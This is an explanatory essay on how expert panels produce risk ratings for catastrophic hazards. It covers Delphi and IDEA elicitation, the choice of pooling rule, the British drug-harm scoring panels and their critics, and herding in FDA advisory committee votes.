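# Expert risk ratings for catastrophic hazards: how reliable they are and how free from political pressure

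## What expert risk ratings are and how panels produce them

An expert risk rating is a number or grade that specialists give a hazard for its likelihood, severity or both. Governments use these ratings to rank drugs by harm, choose which emergencies to prepare for and estimate how likely a reactor accident is. A rating can be a probability (2% within ten years), a score out of 100 or a square on a grid. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register places emergencies such as pandemics and cyber attacks on such a grid, with bands of likelihood along the bottom and bands of impact up the side.

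Most ratings come from a panel. Some panels talk until they settle on a grade. Others follow an *elicitation*, a set procedure for drawing judgments from experts and recording them as numbers. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace the first attempt at a standard procedure to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in 1975 documented its use of expert judgment and opened the process to scientific review. The commission found that its experts disagreed widely. Researchers are still working out how to combine such differing answers and how to tell whether the combined answer is any good.

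### Why anyone asks experts

An expert panel is unnecessary when there are plenty of past cases. A motor insurer, for example, can price next year's accidents from their *base rate*, which is how often an event of a given kind has happened. Catastrophic hazards seldom have a base rate because they are too rare or too new. Panels are also used when specialists dispute what the data show, or when a hazard does several kinds of harm that no single measurement covers. "Catastrophic" has no fixed threshold. It may mean a million deaths in one study and a tenth of humanity in another, so their figures may describe different events.

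Colson and Cooke consider expert judgment ideal for questions that measurement could answer in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is in humans. They rule it out for the speed of light, which physicists can measure, and for the behaviour of a god, about which no science exists. They also warn, drawing on earlier work, that there may be no predictive expertise to draw on when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. This warning applies to many catastrophic hazards, such as wars and terrorist attacks, which depend on people's decisions.

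Dalkey (1969) classed judgments of this sort as opinion in *The Delphi Method*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. He placed opinion between knowledge, which has strong evidence behind it, and speculation, which has almost none, and wrote that any statement of opinion has a reasonable chance of being false.

### Hazard, harm, probability and value

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard vocabulary of safety engineering. A *hazard* is a source of risk, such as a cracked dam. *Harm* is the bad outcome, such as people drowning or houses washing away. *Risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A rating therefore means little until the panel has specified a scenario and a period, because "the dam fails" could mean a leak this year or a collapse this century.

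Some analysts split the probability further. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often someone starts a chain of events by the chance that the chain runs to its end and by the damage that follows. For example, ten attempted cyber attacks a year, each with a 5% chance of causing a $2 million loss, give an expected loss of $1 million a year. Murray and colleagues ask experts for many of these inputs because there is little data yet linking actual losses to AI systems.

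A *value judgment* is a different kind of input. It answers a question such as how many ruined houses count as much as one death, or how large a risk a town should accept in return for cheap electricity. Engineers have no special authority on these questions, and Touzet and colleagues leave the level of tolerable risk to policymakers. Yet value judgments enter many ratings through the weights, for instance in multicriteria decision analysis, where a panel scores each option on several criteria and adds up the weighted scores. Dalkey assumed that a group making such judgments is trying to estimate a correct answer, although by his account the prevailing opinion in 1969 was that they cannot be true or accurate in any clear sense. He drew from his assumption some consequences that researchers could check: the answers should cluster, members should move closer together once they see one another's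 answers, and two similar groups should arrive at similar weights. The public could still reject a set of weights that passed all these checks.

### Four routes to a single number

In *open discussion*, members meet and argue until everyone can accept a figure. A member who knows a relevant fact can tell the others at once. But according to Dalkey, the person who talks most sways the group, though he saw "very little correlation between pressure of speech and knowledge". He also noted that much of the talk serves the interests of individuals or the group rather than helping to solve the problem, and that members bend towards the majority.

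A *vote* is quicker and produces a count, but it omits most of what the members believe. If a panel votes on whether a risk exceeds 10%, an expert who thinks it is 9% and an expert who thinks it is 0.01% vote the same way.

In *anonymous Delphi rounds*, experts answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. In *mathematical pooling*, an analyst combines the experts' numbers with a formula, and the experts don't have to meet or agree. Real procedures mix these methods. Delphi uses a formula to combine the final answers, and in the IDEA protocol experts make private estimates, discuss them as a group and then make a second private estimate.

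### The Delphi method

RAND researchers developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical version and recommend some changes to it.

1. A facilitator recruits the panel. Rowe and Wright advise between 5 and 20 people from different specialities. Members do not learn who gave which answer.
2. Members write down which issues matter, and the facilitator turns their lists into a questionnaire. Many organisers skip this step and write the questions themselves.
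3. Each member privately gives a number for every question.
4. The facilitator sends back the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. Members whose numbers lie outside the quartiles explain why, anonymously.
5. Members revise, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle, usually after about three rounds of numbers. The average or median of the last round becomes the panel's answer.

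Dalkey argued that anonymity reduces the influence of dominant members, that controlled feedback cuts out irrelevant talk, and that combining the answers statistically eases the pressure to conform and ensures that every member's answer counts toward the result.

In an earlier experiment by Rowe and Wright, group members who received other people's reasons as feedback changed their forecasts less often than members who received only averages, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth. Rowe and Wright therefore tentatively suggest collecting reasons from everyone, including people whose answers are near the middle. They also warn against adding rounds to force agreement, because members with good grounds for a different answer should keep it and each extra round loses some participants.

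Answers nearly always converge over the rounds, which can be mistaken for progress. Rowe and Wright cite a study by Jolson and Rossow in which separate panels of computing staff and naval personnel estimated factual quantities. The panels grew more accurate from round to round on questions from their own fields but less accurate on other questions.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA is a modified Delphi method that has four steps (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) and does not require consensus. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) ran it remotely, mostly by email, with 14 questions about future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. One question was how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, surveyors would count per two-minute tow on a particular reef. The team invited 305 people and randomly assigned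 the 76 who completed the first round to eight groups.

In the *investigate* step, participants had two weeks to study the questions alone and return private estimates. For each question they gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the true value. Earlier research had found that this format reduces overconfidence, the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. Because participants chose their own confidence levels, the team then rescaled every range to 80% confidence by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 80 over the stated confidence. For example, if an expert gave a best guess of 5% and a range of 2% to 11% with 60% confidence, the rescaled range would be 1% to 13%.

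In the *discuss* step, each group looked at a chart of its members' anonymous estimates and exchanged comments through a facilitator for about ten days. This let participants share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording. It also led one participant to correct a mistaken estimate of the starfish count from 60 to 0.6, and the surveyors later recorded 0.14.

Participants then made a second private *estimate*. Of the 58 who stayed for this round, 45 changed at least one answer. Finally, the team *aggregated* the answers by averaging the best guesses, lower bounds and upper bounds within each group. If the 60 had stood, it alone would have made the average of a ten-person group at least 6.

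Hemming and colleagues contrast this with the policies of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which assesses the extinction risk of species. Both bodies want expert groups to reach consensus but, according to Hemming and colleagues, offer little or no advice on how to do it. IDEA also works for scores that are not probabilities. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants scored emerging issues anonymously in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort the scores. Murray and colleagues, who apply IDEA to cyber attacks that use AI, report that one risk model can take its experts up to a month of part-time work.

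### Five answers, several results

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a dam will fail within 50 years, and they answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%. The mean is 9.8% and the median is 2%. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five numbers (400), is about 3.3%. The table shows these results and how they change if one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Pooling rule | Original answers | If 40% becomes 80% | If one 1% becomes 0.01% |
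|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.8% | 17.8% | 9.6% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean | 3.3% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Average of log-odds | 3.6% | 5.1% | 1.5% |

An analyst who takes the mean in effect assumes that each expert is equally likely to be right about the dam. The lone pessimist then contributes 8 of the mean's 9.8 percentage points, which is reasonable if she has seen a crack that the others missed but not if she misread the question. When a hazard's true probability is near zero, experts can overestimate it by much more than they can underestimate it, so the mean tends to be too high.

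Using the median means assuming that the middle of the panel is the best guide and that the distance of the outlying answers carries no information. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* that this protects the result from outliers but makes it worse than the mean when the outlier lies in the direction of the truth.

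The geometric mean suits experts who err by multiples, so that an answer ten times too high is as bad as one ten times too low. Dalkey found support for this in experiments with students, whose first answers to numerical questions spread out by ratios. However, if one expert answers zero, the whole result is zero. The geometric mean can also give inconsistent probabilities. For the five chances of failure it is 3.3%, and for the five chances of survival it is 88.6%, which do not add up to 100%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (the chance of failure divided by the chance of survival) removes that inconsistency, and Hanea and colleagues cite studies in which this method performed better than other simple rules.

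These differences can change a decision. Suppose a failure would cost $1 billion and a repair that removes the risk costs $50 million. The expected loss is $98 million using the mean, which justifies the repair, but $20 million using the median and $33 million using the geometric mean, which do not. An official who chooses the rule after seeing the experts' answers can therefore influence the decision, which is a strong reason to fix the rule beforehand. All four rules weight the experts equally. Under performance weighting, analysts give more weight to experts who did better on *seed questions*, whose answers the analysts know or will learn but the experts do not know when they respond.

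### Error and influence

*Reliability* is how closely a second panel, or the same panel on another day, would match the first ratings. Dalkey measured it by correlating the median answers of pairs of groups, and found that the correlation rose steadily with group size. But he drew those groups at random from a pool of respondents, and he remarked that small advisory bodies are probably never chosen that way. Two panels picked by different ministers may differ more than his results suggest.

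*Validity* is the degree to which a rating matches the harm or probability it is meant to describe. Checking it requires comparing the rating with an actual outcome, and outcomes are hard to obtain. Even on the Great Barrier Reef, Hemming and colleagues lost one of their 14 outcomes because the method of recording stranded turtles changed during the study. Colson and Cooke complain that high-level committees usually ask the public to trust their members' credentials, rather than the members' record of accurate judgments, which is what matters.

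*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events rated at 10% happen about one time in ten. Observed frequencies are a weak test of calibration when events are rare. If an expert rates 50 unrelated hazards at 1% each when the true chance of each is 3%, there is a 22% probability that none of them occurs and her record doesn't reveal the error.

A panel has *political independence* if it can reach and publish a rating without its appointers or funders changing the rating or punishing its members.

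A panel can have some of these properties and lack the others. Suppose that 5% of dams of a certain type fail within 50 years. Two panels, working separately, both estimate 1% because they rely on the same outdated inspection manual. Their estimates are consistent but too low by a factor of five. A third panel has secure appointments, its own budget and the right to publish, and nobody pressures it, but its estimate of 20% is four times too high. A fourth panel concludes that the figure is 9%, but a minister who dislikes bad news persuades it to publish 5%. The published figure happens to be correct, but the panel was not independent.

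In Dalkey's experiments, the average error of the groups was larger than random scatter around the true answer would produce, so members must have tended to err in the same direction.

A rating can fail through *error*, when the experts' honest judgment does not match the world, or through *influence*, when someone with power over the panel or a stake in its answer moves the rating for reasons other than evidence. Influence can enter through the choice of members, the wording of the question, the pooling rule, the editing of the report or the threat of dismissal. Repeat panels help detect error by exposing unreliable ratings, while measured harms, seed questions, forecasts that have come due and later accidents test validity. Evidence about influence comes from the rules for appointing and dismissing members, their financial interests, differences between drafts and published reports, and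 records of what happened to advisers whose findings displeased a government.

If a government publishes a 1% failure risk for dams that fail 5% of the time, its experts may have been mistaken or someone may have changed their figure. Outcomes alone cannot distinguish between these explanations; only the experts' own estimates can. Delphi and IDEA organisers collect an estimate from each member and can keep them, so an outsider with access could recompute the result. The anonymity in both methods protects members from pressure by one another, but it does not prevent an appointer from choosing a panel likely to give the answer he wants.

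## Inside a rating session: the British drug-harm panels

British drug law contains an official risk rating. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 puts illegal drugs in class A, B or C, supposedly according to how dangerous they are, and the class determines the penalties for possessing or supplying them. In *Development of a rational scale to assess the harm of drugs* (2007), the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, with King and other colleagues, argued that this system had developed haphazardly, with little scientific basis, and they asked experts to score the drugs instead. In 2010 Nutt and two co-authors published a second exercise with a more elaborate method. Together, the two papers describe in unusual detail how a panel arrives at its scores.

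### Nine criteria and a four-point scale

The 2007 study divided harm into physical harm, dependence and social harm, with three criteria for each. Experts scored each drug on every criterion as 0 (no risk), 1 (some), 2 (moderate) or 3 (extreme). A drug's overall score was the unweighted average of its nine criterion scores.

Two groups scored the drugs. Nutt and colleagues sent a questionnaire on 14 drugs to 77 psychiatrists who specialised in addiction, and 29 replied. The second group, whose members came from chemistry, pharmacology, forensic science, medicine, the law and the police, scored 20 drugs over four meetings, with 8 to 16 people taking part. Members first scored alone, then discussed the scores as a group, paying particular attention to the reasons for outlying ones. Anyone could then revise their scores. Nutt and colleagues describe these meetings as Delphi-style, but the procedure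 was closer to the IDEA protocol because members discussed their scores face to face.

The table gives the second group's average scores for four of the drugs. The bottom row averages the three category means in the paper.

| Criterion | Heroin | Alcohol | Tobacco | Ecstasy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute physical harm | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Chronic physical harm | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Harm from injecting | 3.0 | none given | 0 | 0 |
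| Intensity of pleasure | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Psychological dependence | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Physical dependence | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Intoxication | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Other social harm | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Health-care costs | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Overall | 2.77 | 1.85 | 1.62 | 1.09 |

Heroin came first, alcohol fifth, tobacco ninth and ecstasy eighteenth. Three of the eight highest-scoring drugs were in class A, and so were three of the eight lowest.

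Small decisions by the analysts can change a drug's ranking. Alcohol has no score for injecting, and its published average for physical harm, 1.40, is roughly the result of counting the missing score as zero. This is defensible, because tobacco and cannabis scored zero on the same criterion. But leaving the missing score out of the average would raise alcohol's overall score to about 2.1, level with barbiturates in third place.

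A bigger weakness is the equal weighting. A poison that scored 3 for acute harm and 0 on everything else would average 0.33, less than half the score of khat, the mildest drug on the list. Tobacco scored 2.9 for chronic harm and could take up to ten years off a smoker's life, but low scores for intoxication and acute harm pulled it down to ninth. Nutt and colleagues conceded that an average would not validly indicate the harm of MPTP, a contaminant of some designer drugs that can cause an extreme form of Parkinson's disease after a single dose. They suggested multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) as a possible remedy.

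### One day in June 2010

The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), the statutory body that advises British ministers on drug control, developed the criteria for the second exercise at meetings in 2009. Its *Consideration of the use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* sets out the method. Nine of the 16 criteria cover harm to users (such as dependence, or the loss of a job or home), and the other seven cover harm to others (such as crime, injury and family breakdown). The council called its model "illustrative rather than absolute" and said it still needed outside scrutiny and full validation.

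*Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) describes a one-day workshop of the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, a body outside government that formed after the home secretary dismissed Nutt as an adviser in 2009. Committee members and two outside specialists in "legal highs" (new drugs that the law did not yet cover) scored 20 drugs on all 16 criteria. A specialist in decision analysis ran the meeting.

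On each criterion, the panel gave 100 to the most harmful drug on the list and 0 for no harm. A score of 50 was supposed to mean half as much harm as the worst drug. The four-point scale used in 2007 could not represent such ratios, and two drugs could both get its top mark even if one was several times as harmful as the other.

Even scoring a drug on a single criterion involves value judgments. The criterion called drug-specific mortality concerns how close a drug's usual dose is to a lethal one. The ACMD draft proposed a score of 100 if three usual doses would kill and 50 if it took ten. A linear scale would give the second drug 30. The council acknowledged that its scale was not linear and described the choice of curve as a value judgment about how quickly harm increases as the safety margin shrinks.

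The 2010 panel had to score 20 drugs on 16 criteria, which makes 320 scores. A ten-hour day without breaks would allow less than two minutes for each, with no time left for the weights. The 2007 group had needed four meetings for its 180 scores because, according to Nutt and colleagues, the process was too complex to cover more than a few drugs at a time. The 2010 panel scored by open discussion, whereas the 2007 experts had written down their own scores first. Nutt and colleagues regard the discussion as a strength because people often changed a suggested score after hearing about others' experience. But according to Dalkey, the person who talks most in an open discussion has the most influence.

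### How swing weighting works

A score of 100 marks the worst drug on a given criterion, so a 100 for environmental damage and a 100 for crime may represent harms of very different importance. The council compared this to thermometers. Going from 0 to 100 is a much larger change in temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit, so readings from the two scales can't be added without converting them first. The panel converts its scores using swing weights. To set them, the facilitator asks the panel how big the step, or swing, is from no harm to the worst drug's harm on a criterion, and how much they care about that difference.

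The panel began with the four criteria for physical harm to users. It judged that *drug-related mortality*, which covers lives shortened by road accidents, lung cancer, HIV or suicide, had the largest swing, and gave it a provisional weight of 100. It judged the next largest swing, in *drug-specific mortality*, to be 80% as great and gave that criterion a provisional weight of 80.

The panel did the same within every other cluster of criteria and then compared the clusters by their largest swings. At the last step it set the most important swing in harm to users against the most important swing in harm to others. A computer program then shrank all 16 weights so that they added up to 100 while their ratios stayed the same. Drug-related mortality ended with a weight of 6.4 and drug-specific mortality with 5.1, which is 80% of 6.4. (One sentence in the paper applies the factor of 0.8 to drug-related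 mortality instead, but the final weights fit the panel's stated judgment.)

The program calculated a drug's total by multiplying each score by its weight, dividing by 100 and adding up the results. A drug that scored 100 for drug-specific mortality gained 5.1 points, and one that scored 50 for drug-related mortality gained 3.2.

The panel gave its heaviest weight, 12.8, to economic cost, exactly twice the weight it gave to drug-related mortality. Because these are swing weights, they mean the panel judged the gap between a drug that costs the country nothing and the costliest drug on the list to matter twice as much as the gap between a drug that shortens no lives and the one that shortens them most. They do not mean the panel valued money above life. If the costliest drug dropped off the list, the gap in economic cost would shrink, and the panel would have to lower that weight.

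The seven criteria for harms to others have a combined weight of 54 out of 100, against 46 for the nine that concern users. Four of those seven, economic cost, injury, crime and family adversities, together account for 43 points.

### Results, and how much the weights matter

Alcohol came first with 72 points, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Metamfetamine was a distant fourth with 33. Tobacco scored 26, cannabis 20, ecstasy 9 and LSD 7. Most of alcohol's lead came from its 46 points for harm to others, out of a possible 54. On harm to users alone, it ranked fourth, behind crack, heroin and metamfetamine.

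Nutt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.04 between these scores and the legal classes, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relation. Ecstasy and LSD were in class A, while alcohol and tobacco were not in any class.

The published part scores are enough to check whether a panel with different values would have ranked a different drug as most harmful. These scores already include the group weights, so the first step is to remove them. Alcohol scored 26 out of a possible 46 points for harm to users and 46 out of a possible 54 for harm to others, which convert to 56.5 and 85.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. Crack scored 37 and 17, which convert to 80.4 and 31.5.

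Now let *w* be the share of the total weight that goes to harm to users.

Alcohol's total = 56.5*w* + 85.2(1 − *w*)

Crack's total = 80.4*w* + 31.5(1 − *w*)

Crack scores 23.9 points higher than alcohol for harm to users and 53.7 points lower for harm to others. If *w* is the weight on harm to users, the totals are equal when 23.9*w* = 53.7(1 − *w*), so *w* = 53.7 ÷ 77.6, or about 69%. Nutt and colleagues likewise report that this weight would have to rise from 46% to "nearly 70%" before crack came first.

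| Weight on harm to users | Alcohol | Heroin | Crack cocaine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85 | 39 | 31 |
| 46% (the panel's choice) | 72 | 55 | 54 |
| 60% | 68 | 60 | 61 |
| 70% | 65 | 63 | 66 |
| 100% | 57 | 74 | 80 |

Someone who thinks the law should protect only third parties would look first at the top row, where alcohol leads by even more. A doctor advising a patient would look at the bottom row, where alcohol is well behind. So people with quite different values could still rank alcohol first, but the ranking depends on the question they are asking.

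Nutt and colleagues tested single criteria in the same way. Heroin would overtake alcohol only if one of the two mortality weights rose by more than 15 points, and tobacco would come first only if the weight on drug-specific damage, such as cirrhosis and strokes, rose from about 4% to just over 70%. They call the model very stable, but they also say that a combination of modest changes could shift the rankings substantially, and their tests did not vary the scores. If the weight on users were 60% and the panel had overrated alcohol's harm to others by a quarter, scoring it 85 instead of 68, alcohol's corrected overall score would tie with crack's at 61.

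### What an outsider can reconstruct

Anyone who doubts the 72 can trace it to the criteria that produced it and see how different weights change it, as in the calculation above. A minister cannot test a committee's one-word opinion, such as "severe", in this way. Nutt and colleagues also disclose that the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, a British charity, funded the work and hired a company to run it. Lawrence Phillips, one of the three authors, was a director of that company and received a fee.

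Knowing how a panel reached a number does not establish that the number is right. Nutt and colleagues admit that nobody can check the weights against objective data. Some of the scores can be compared with measured harms such as deaths, but many criteria had no data, and Nutt and colleagues considered the panel the best available substitute.

The 2010 study gives only one agreed score for each drug on each criterion, so outsiders cannot see how far the experts disagreed or whether the group followed one or two confident members. Neither paper gives the panel's reasons for each score. Murphy, in *Assessing drug-related harm*, worried that the 2007 study had underestimated the harm of ecstasy, because researchers had reported memory problems in some users two and a half years after they last took it. Ecstasy scored 1.6 out of 3 for chronic harm, but readers cannot tell whether the panel considered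 and discounted those findings or overlooked them.

### The case against a single score

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, think that nobody can build a sound ranking of this kind, and that even a perfect one would not be enough for a government to decide which drugs to ban. ("Scheduling" a drug means putting it on the list of controlled substances.)

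Part of their complaint is that the 2010 model measures harm to users per person but harm to others mostly for the country as a whole, so the total describes neither a typical user's risk nor the national burden. They compare tobacco, which scored 26, with GHB, a sedative party drug, which scored 19. Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and about 50,000 GHB users, and few people would believe that tobacco did only a third more damage to the country. The scores are so close because the panel considered the two drugs about equally bad for each user, and the 170-fold difference in the number of users could affect only the part of the score for harm to others.

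ACMD deliberately mixed per-user and total harm in its criteria so that it could compare a very harmful but rare drug with a milder one that many people use, and it presented the mixture as an advantage of the model. Caulkins and colleagues call it "analytical malpractice", because it assumes that a policy cannot reduce harm to users by reducing their number. Their argument is stronger. The mixture also makes the swing weights hard to interpret, since the panel had to compare years lost from one user's life with costs to the entire country. Using either measure consistently would probably have given a clearer answer on alcohol. Alcohol ranks fourth per user, and a count of total harm would have widened its lead over heroin and crack, which far fewer people take.

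Caulkins and colleagues also object to adding up the criteria. One drug may cause more violence and another more overdoses, and converting both harms into one unit requires weights that science cannot determine. They ask why a committee's values should replace the electorate's. The council had itself acknowledged that no evidence could settle whether drug-related crime matters more than drug-related mortality.

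The panel's use of a weighted sum is disputed. Such a sum is valid only if the importance of one criterion does not depend on the scores for the others, a condition that decision analysts call mutual preferential independence. Caulkins and colleagues argue that drug dependence violates this condition. A substance that everyone craved but that did no harm would be like water, and a deadly substance that attracted nobody would be like arsenic. Neither would be much of a drug problem, because the danger comes from the combination of dependence and harm, which adding scores does not capture. With the panel's weights, the water-like substance would score 5.7 for dependence alone, about as much as magic mushrooms got in total. The council believed that its criteria met the condition, but its report does not show how it tested them. It is unclear how far this distorted the actual ranking, since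 no drug on the list resembles water. A model that multiplied dependence by the other harms would give some indication, although Caulkins and colleagues warn that experts find such models harder to work with.

The ratings also leave out benefits. Alcohol is legal partly because people enjoy it and lawmakers take that enjoyment into account, while policy ignores the pleasure people get from other drugs. The critics regard this difference as a political fact that an analysis should not take as a premise. Nutt and colleagues had listed the omission of benefits among the limits of their study, and noted that alcohol and tobacco also provide jobs and tax revenue.

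The most important practical objection is that much of the harm depends on the law. Small illegal laboratories that make metamfetamine pollute their surroundings, and that pollution would disappear if factories could make the drug legally. The costs of police and prisons also depend on what the state prohibits. Nutt and colleagues accept that an ideal model would separate the harm of a drug from the harm of the system that controls it, but theirs does not. A commenter on the Transnational Institute's website goes further and argues that a drug has no harm in itself, because the harm depends on the dose, the purity and the kind of user.

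Caulkins and colleagues conclude that a government should compare policies rather than substances. It needs to know how much total harm would change if it banned or legalised a drug, and a score for the drug's harm under present law does not show this. A ban on alcohol would affect tens of millions of drinkers and might create a violent black market, as it did in the United States in the 1920s. A ban on GHB is cheap to enforce because so few people want it. Alcohol can therefore be the most harmful drug in Britain and still be a poor candidate for prohibition. A government also cannot simply ban every drug above a certain score, because any cutoff between 27 and 54 would ban crack but permit powder cocaine, which is easily made into crack.

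On this view, a correlation of 0.04 is evidence against the claim that classes A, B and C reflect how dangerous the drugs are, provided one accepts the panel's measure of danger. It does not prove that the policy is bad.

Caulkins and colleagues propose replacing the ranking with a *harm matrix*, a table with a column for each type of harm. Each drug would have at least two rows, one for its harms under present law and one for its predicted harms under a different law. For instance, they suggest comparing street heroin with heroin that doctors prescribe to addicts. Experts would fill in the cells, and policymakers would decide how to weigh the harms.

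Nutt replied in the same journal, under the title "Let not the best be the enemy of the good". According to Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011), which carries a summary from the journal's publisher, he granted that the model "ain't perfect" but thought it was good enough to be useful. He also pointed out that every decision to classify a drug already reduces its harms to one point on a scale, so politicians are used to such estimates. Two Canadian researchers, Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall, took his side. They argued that governments were ignoring the evidence altogether, and that a country that adopted even these flawed scales would benefit long before the critics had finished improving them.

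Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson replied that a need for simplicity did not make an unsound method sound. If the public has trouble with scales that have several dimensions, they wrote, this is "a hurdle to overcome, not a restraint that needs to be accepted".

Nutt is right that if the law demands a single class for each drug, someone has to combine its many harms into one grade. This is a weaker defence of the panel's particular score, because mixing individual and national harm makes it no simpler. The panel could have published two totals, one per user and one for the whole country, and politicians would have found them no harder to read. A matrix would still require value judgments, such as how much crime counts as much as one death, but ministers would have to make them, and voters could hold ministers to account for them.

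## Studies of discussion, voting and conflicts of interest in panels

The 2010 drug panel set its scores through group discussion, and members often changed a suggested score after hearing from a colleague. These changes may have made the scores more accurate or only brought members into closer agreement. Researchers can distinguish these effects by giving groups questions with known answers, or by comparing panels that do the same work under different rules.

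### Discussion and accuracy

Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, randomly assigned 227 students to 44 small groups and asked each group the same ten questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or older in 2000. Eleven groups met face to face and agreed on answers, eleven used two anonymous Delphi rounds, and eleven were *nominal groups*, whose members estimate privately, talk, and then estimate privately again, much as in IDEA. The rest traded in a prediction market, where the price of a contract serves as the group's estimate.

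The Delphi groups missed the true answers by 5.6 percentage points on average, the nominal groups by 5.9, the markets by 7.1 and the meetings by 7.2. These differences were not statistically significant. The Delphi groups were significantly more accurate than the meetings on two individual questions and significantly less accurate on none.

A harder test compares each method with the plain average of members' initial estimates, which takes only a questionnaire to collect. Delphi beat this average by a modest margin, but the nominal groups and markets did not beat it significantly. The feedback may not account for all of Delphi's gain, because Graefe and Armstrong took the mean of the first estimates but the median of the final ones. One extreme guess could distort the mean but have little effect on the median.

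The students also had little to teach each other, since they shared the same general knowledge, and none had authority over another. Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to do worse where rank matters and members hold different information. They also cite an earlier review by Rowe and Wright, in which Delphi did better than unstructured discussion on numerical tasks in three studies, worse in one and equally well in two. The evidence comparing Delphi with nominal groups is even less settled, with one early experiment favouring nominal groups and two later ones finding no difference.

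Professionals seem to benefit from structured discussion. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops for 123 experts in fields such as medicine, quarantine and ecology. The experts answered five to ten factual questions twice, following much the same steps as in IDEA. Average accuracy improved substantially in all six workshops, but no group answered twice without seeing other people's estimates, so part of the improvement may come from a second look at the questions.

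Agreement is a poor substitute for such a test. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Hofer and colleagues on doctors' peer review of medical care. After discussing cases in pairs, reviewers agreed more with their partners but no more than before with reviewers in other pairs. If discussion had led each pair to the right answer, different pairs should also have moved closer together. A government could run this check on a hazard panel without knowing the true risk by splitting the panel into separate discussion groups.

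### Voting in turn and voting at once

Most of the evidence on voting order comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It asks committees of outside experts to examine the data on a new drug and vote yes or no, then decides itself whether the drug may be sold in the United States. Until 2007 members usually voted aloud, one after another. When the chairman of a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx called on Dr Katona to start, she answered, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

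Voting later is easier because the earlier votes are also evidence. *Herding* means following earlier votes against one's own evidence, and even a sensible expert can do it. Suppose a drug is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each of three panel members studies it separately and reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time.

1. The first member's evidence suggests that the drug is safe. The odds that it is safe are now 4 to 1, or 80%, and he votes yes.
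2. The second member's evidence also suggests that it is safe. Together with the first vote, this raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, and he votes yes. (Had his evidence pointed the other way, the two findings would have cancelled out. Assume that he would then have trusted his own and voted no.)
3. The third member's evidence suggests that the drug is unsafe. Taken alone, it would put the chance of safety at 20%. But she can infer from the two votes that both colleagues had favourable evidence, so the odds are 16 to 1 divided by 4, which is 4 to 1. She votes yes because the drug is still 80% likely to be safe.

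The vote is 3–0, although the evidence was 2–1. The third member would have voted yes whatever her evidence was, so a fourth member would learn nothing from her vote. He would be in the same position she was and would also vote yes, as would everyone after him.

In a panel of three, herding leaves the verdict unchanged, because a third member who follows the other two would have been outvoted anyway. Herding does more harm in larger panels. If eleven people all reason like this, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time when they vote in turn and about 1% of the time when they vote at once. False unanimity also misleads whoever receives the advice. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of FDA committee transcripts, found that the agency followed 97% of the committees' unanimous recommendations and 82% of those that had only a majority.

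The FDA changed how its advisory committees voted after a scandal over financial conflicts of interest. In 2005 a committee narrowly backed Vioxx and a similar drug, Bextra, and it emerged that ten of its 32 members had ties to drug companies. Urfalino and Costa recount this history in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2015), quoted in econsalut's *Secrecy and Publicity in Votes and Debates* (2016), and argue that people had underestimated the effect of voting aloud. From 2007 members voted simultaneously, usually by pressing a button, and explained their votes afterwards.

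Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate how many votes resulted from herding. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from meetings between 1996 and 2014. Under the old rule, members voted in seating order, and the study found no link between where members sat and observable traits such as education. This makes it less likely that forceful or eminent members tended to vote first.

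Newham and Midjord's statistical model assumes that some members consider only their own evidence while others also weigh the earlier votes. About half of members (48%) belonged to the second group. Only about 9% of votes cast in turn were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted the other way without seeing the earlier ones. This share is much lower than 48% because earlier votes often agree with a member's own evidence or are too evenly split to outweigh it. Yet a few herd votes can produce many unanimous results. When they simulated questions on which yes and no were equally likely beforehand, committees were unanimous 25% of the time if members voted in turn and 9% if they voted simultaneously.

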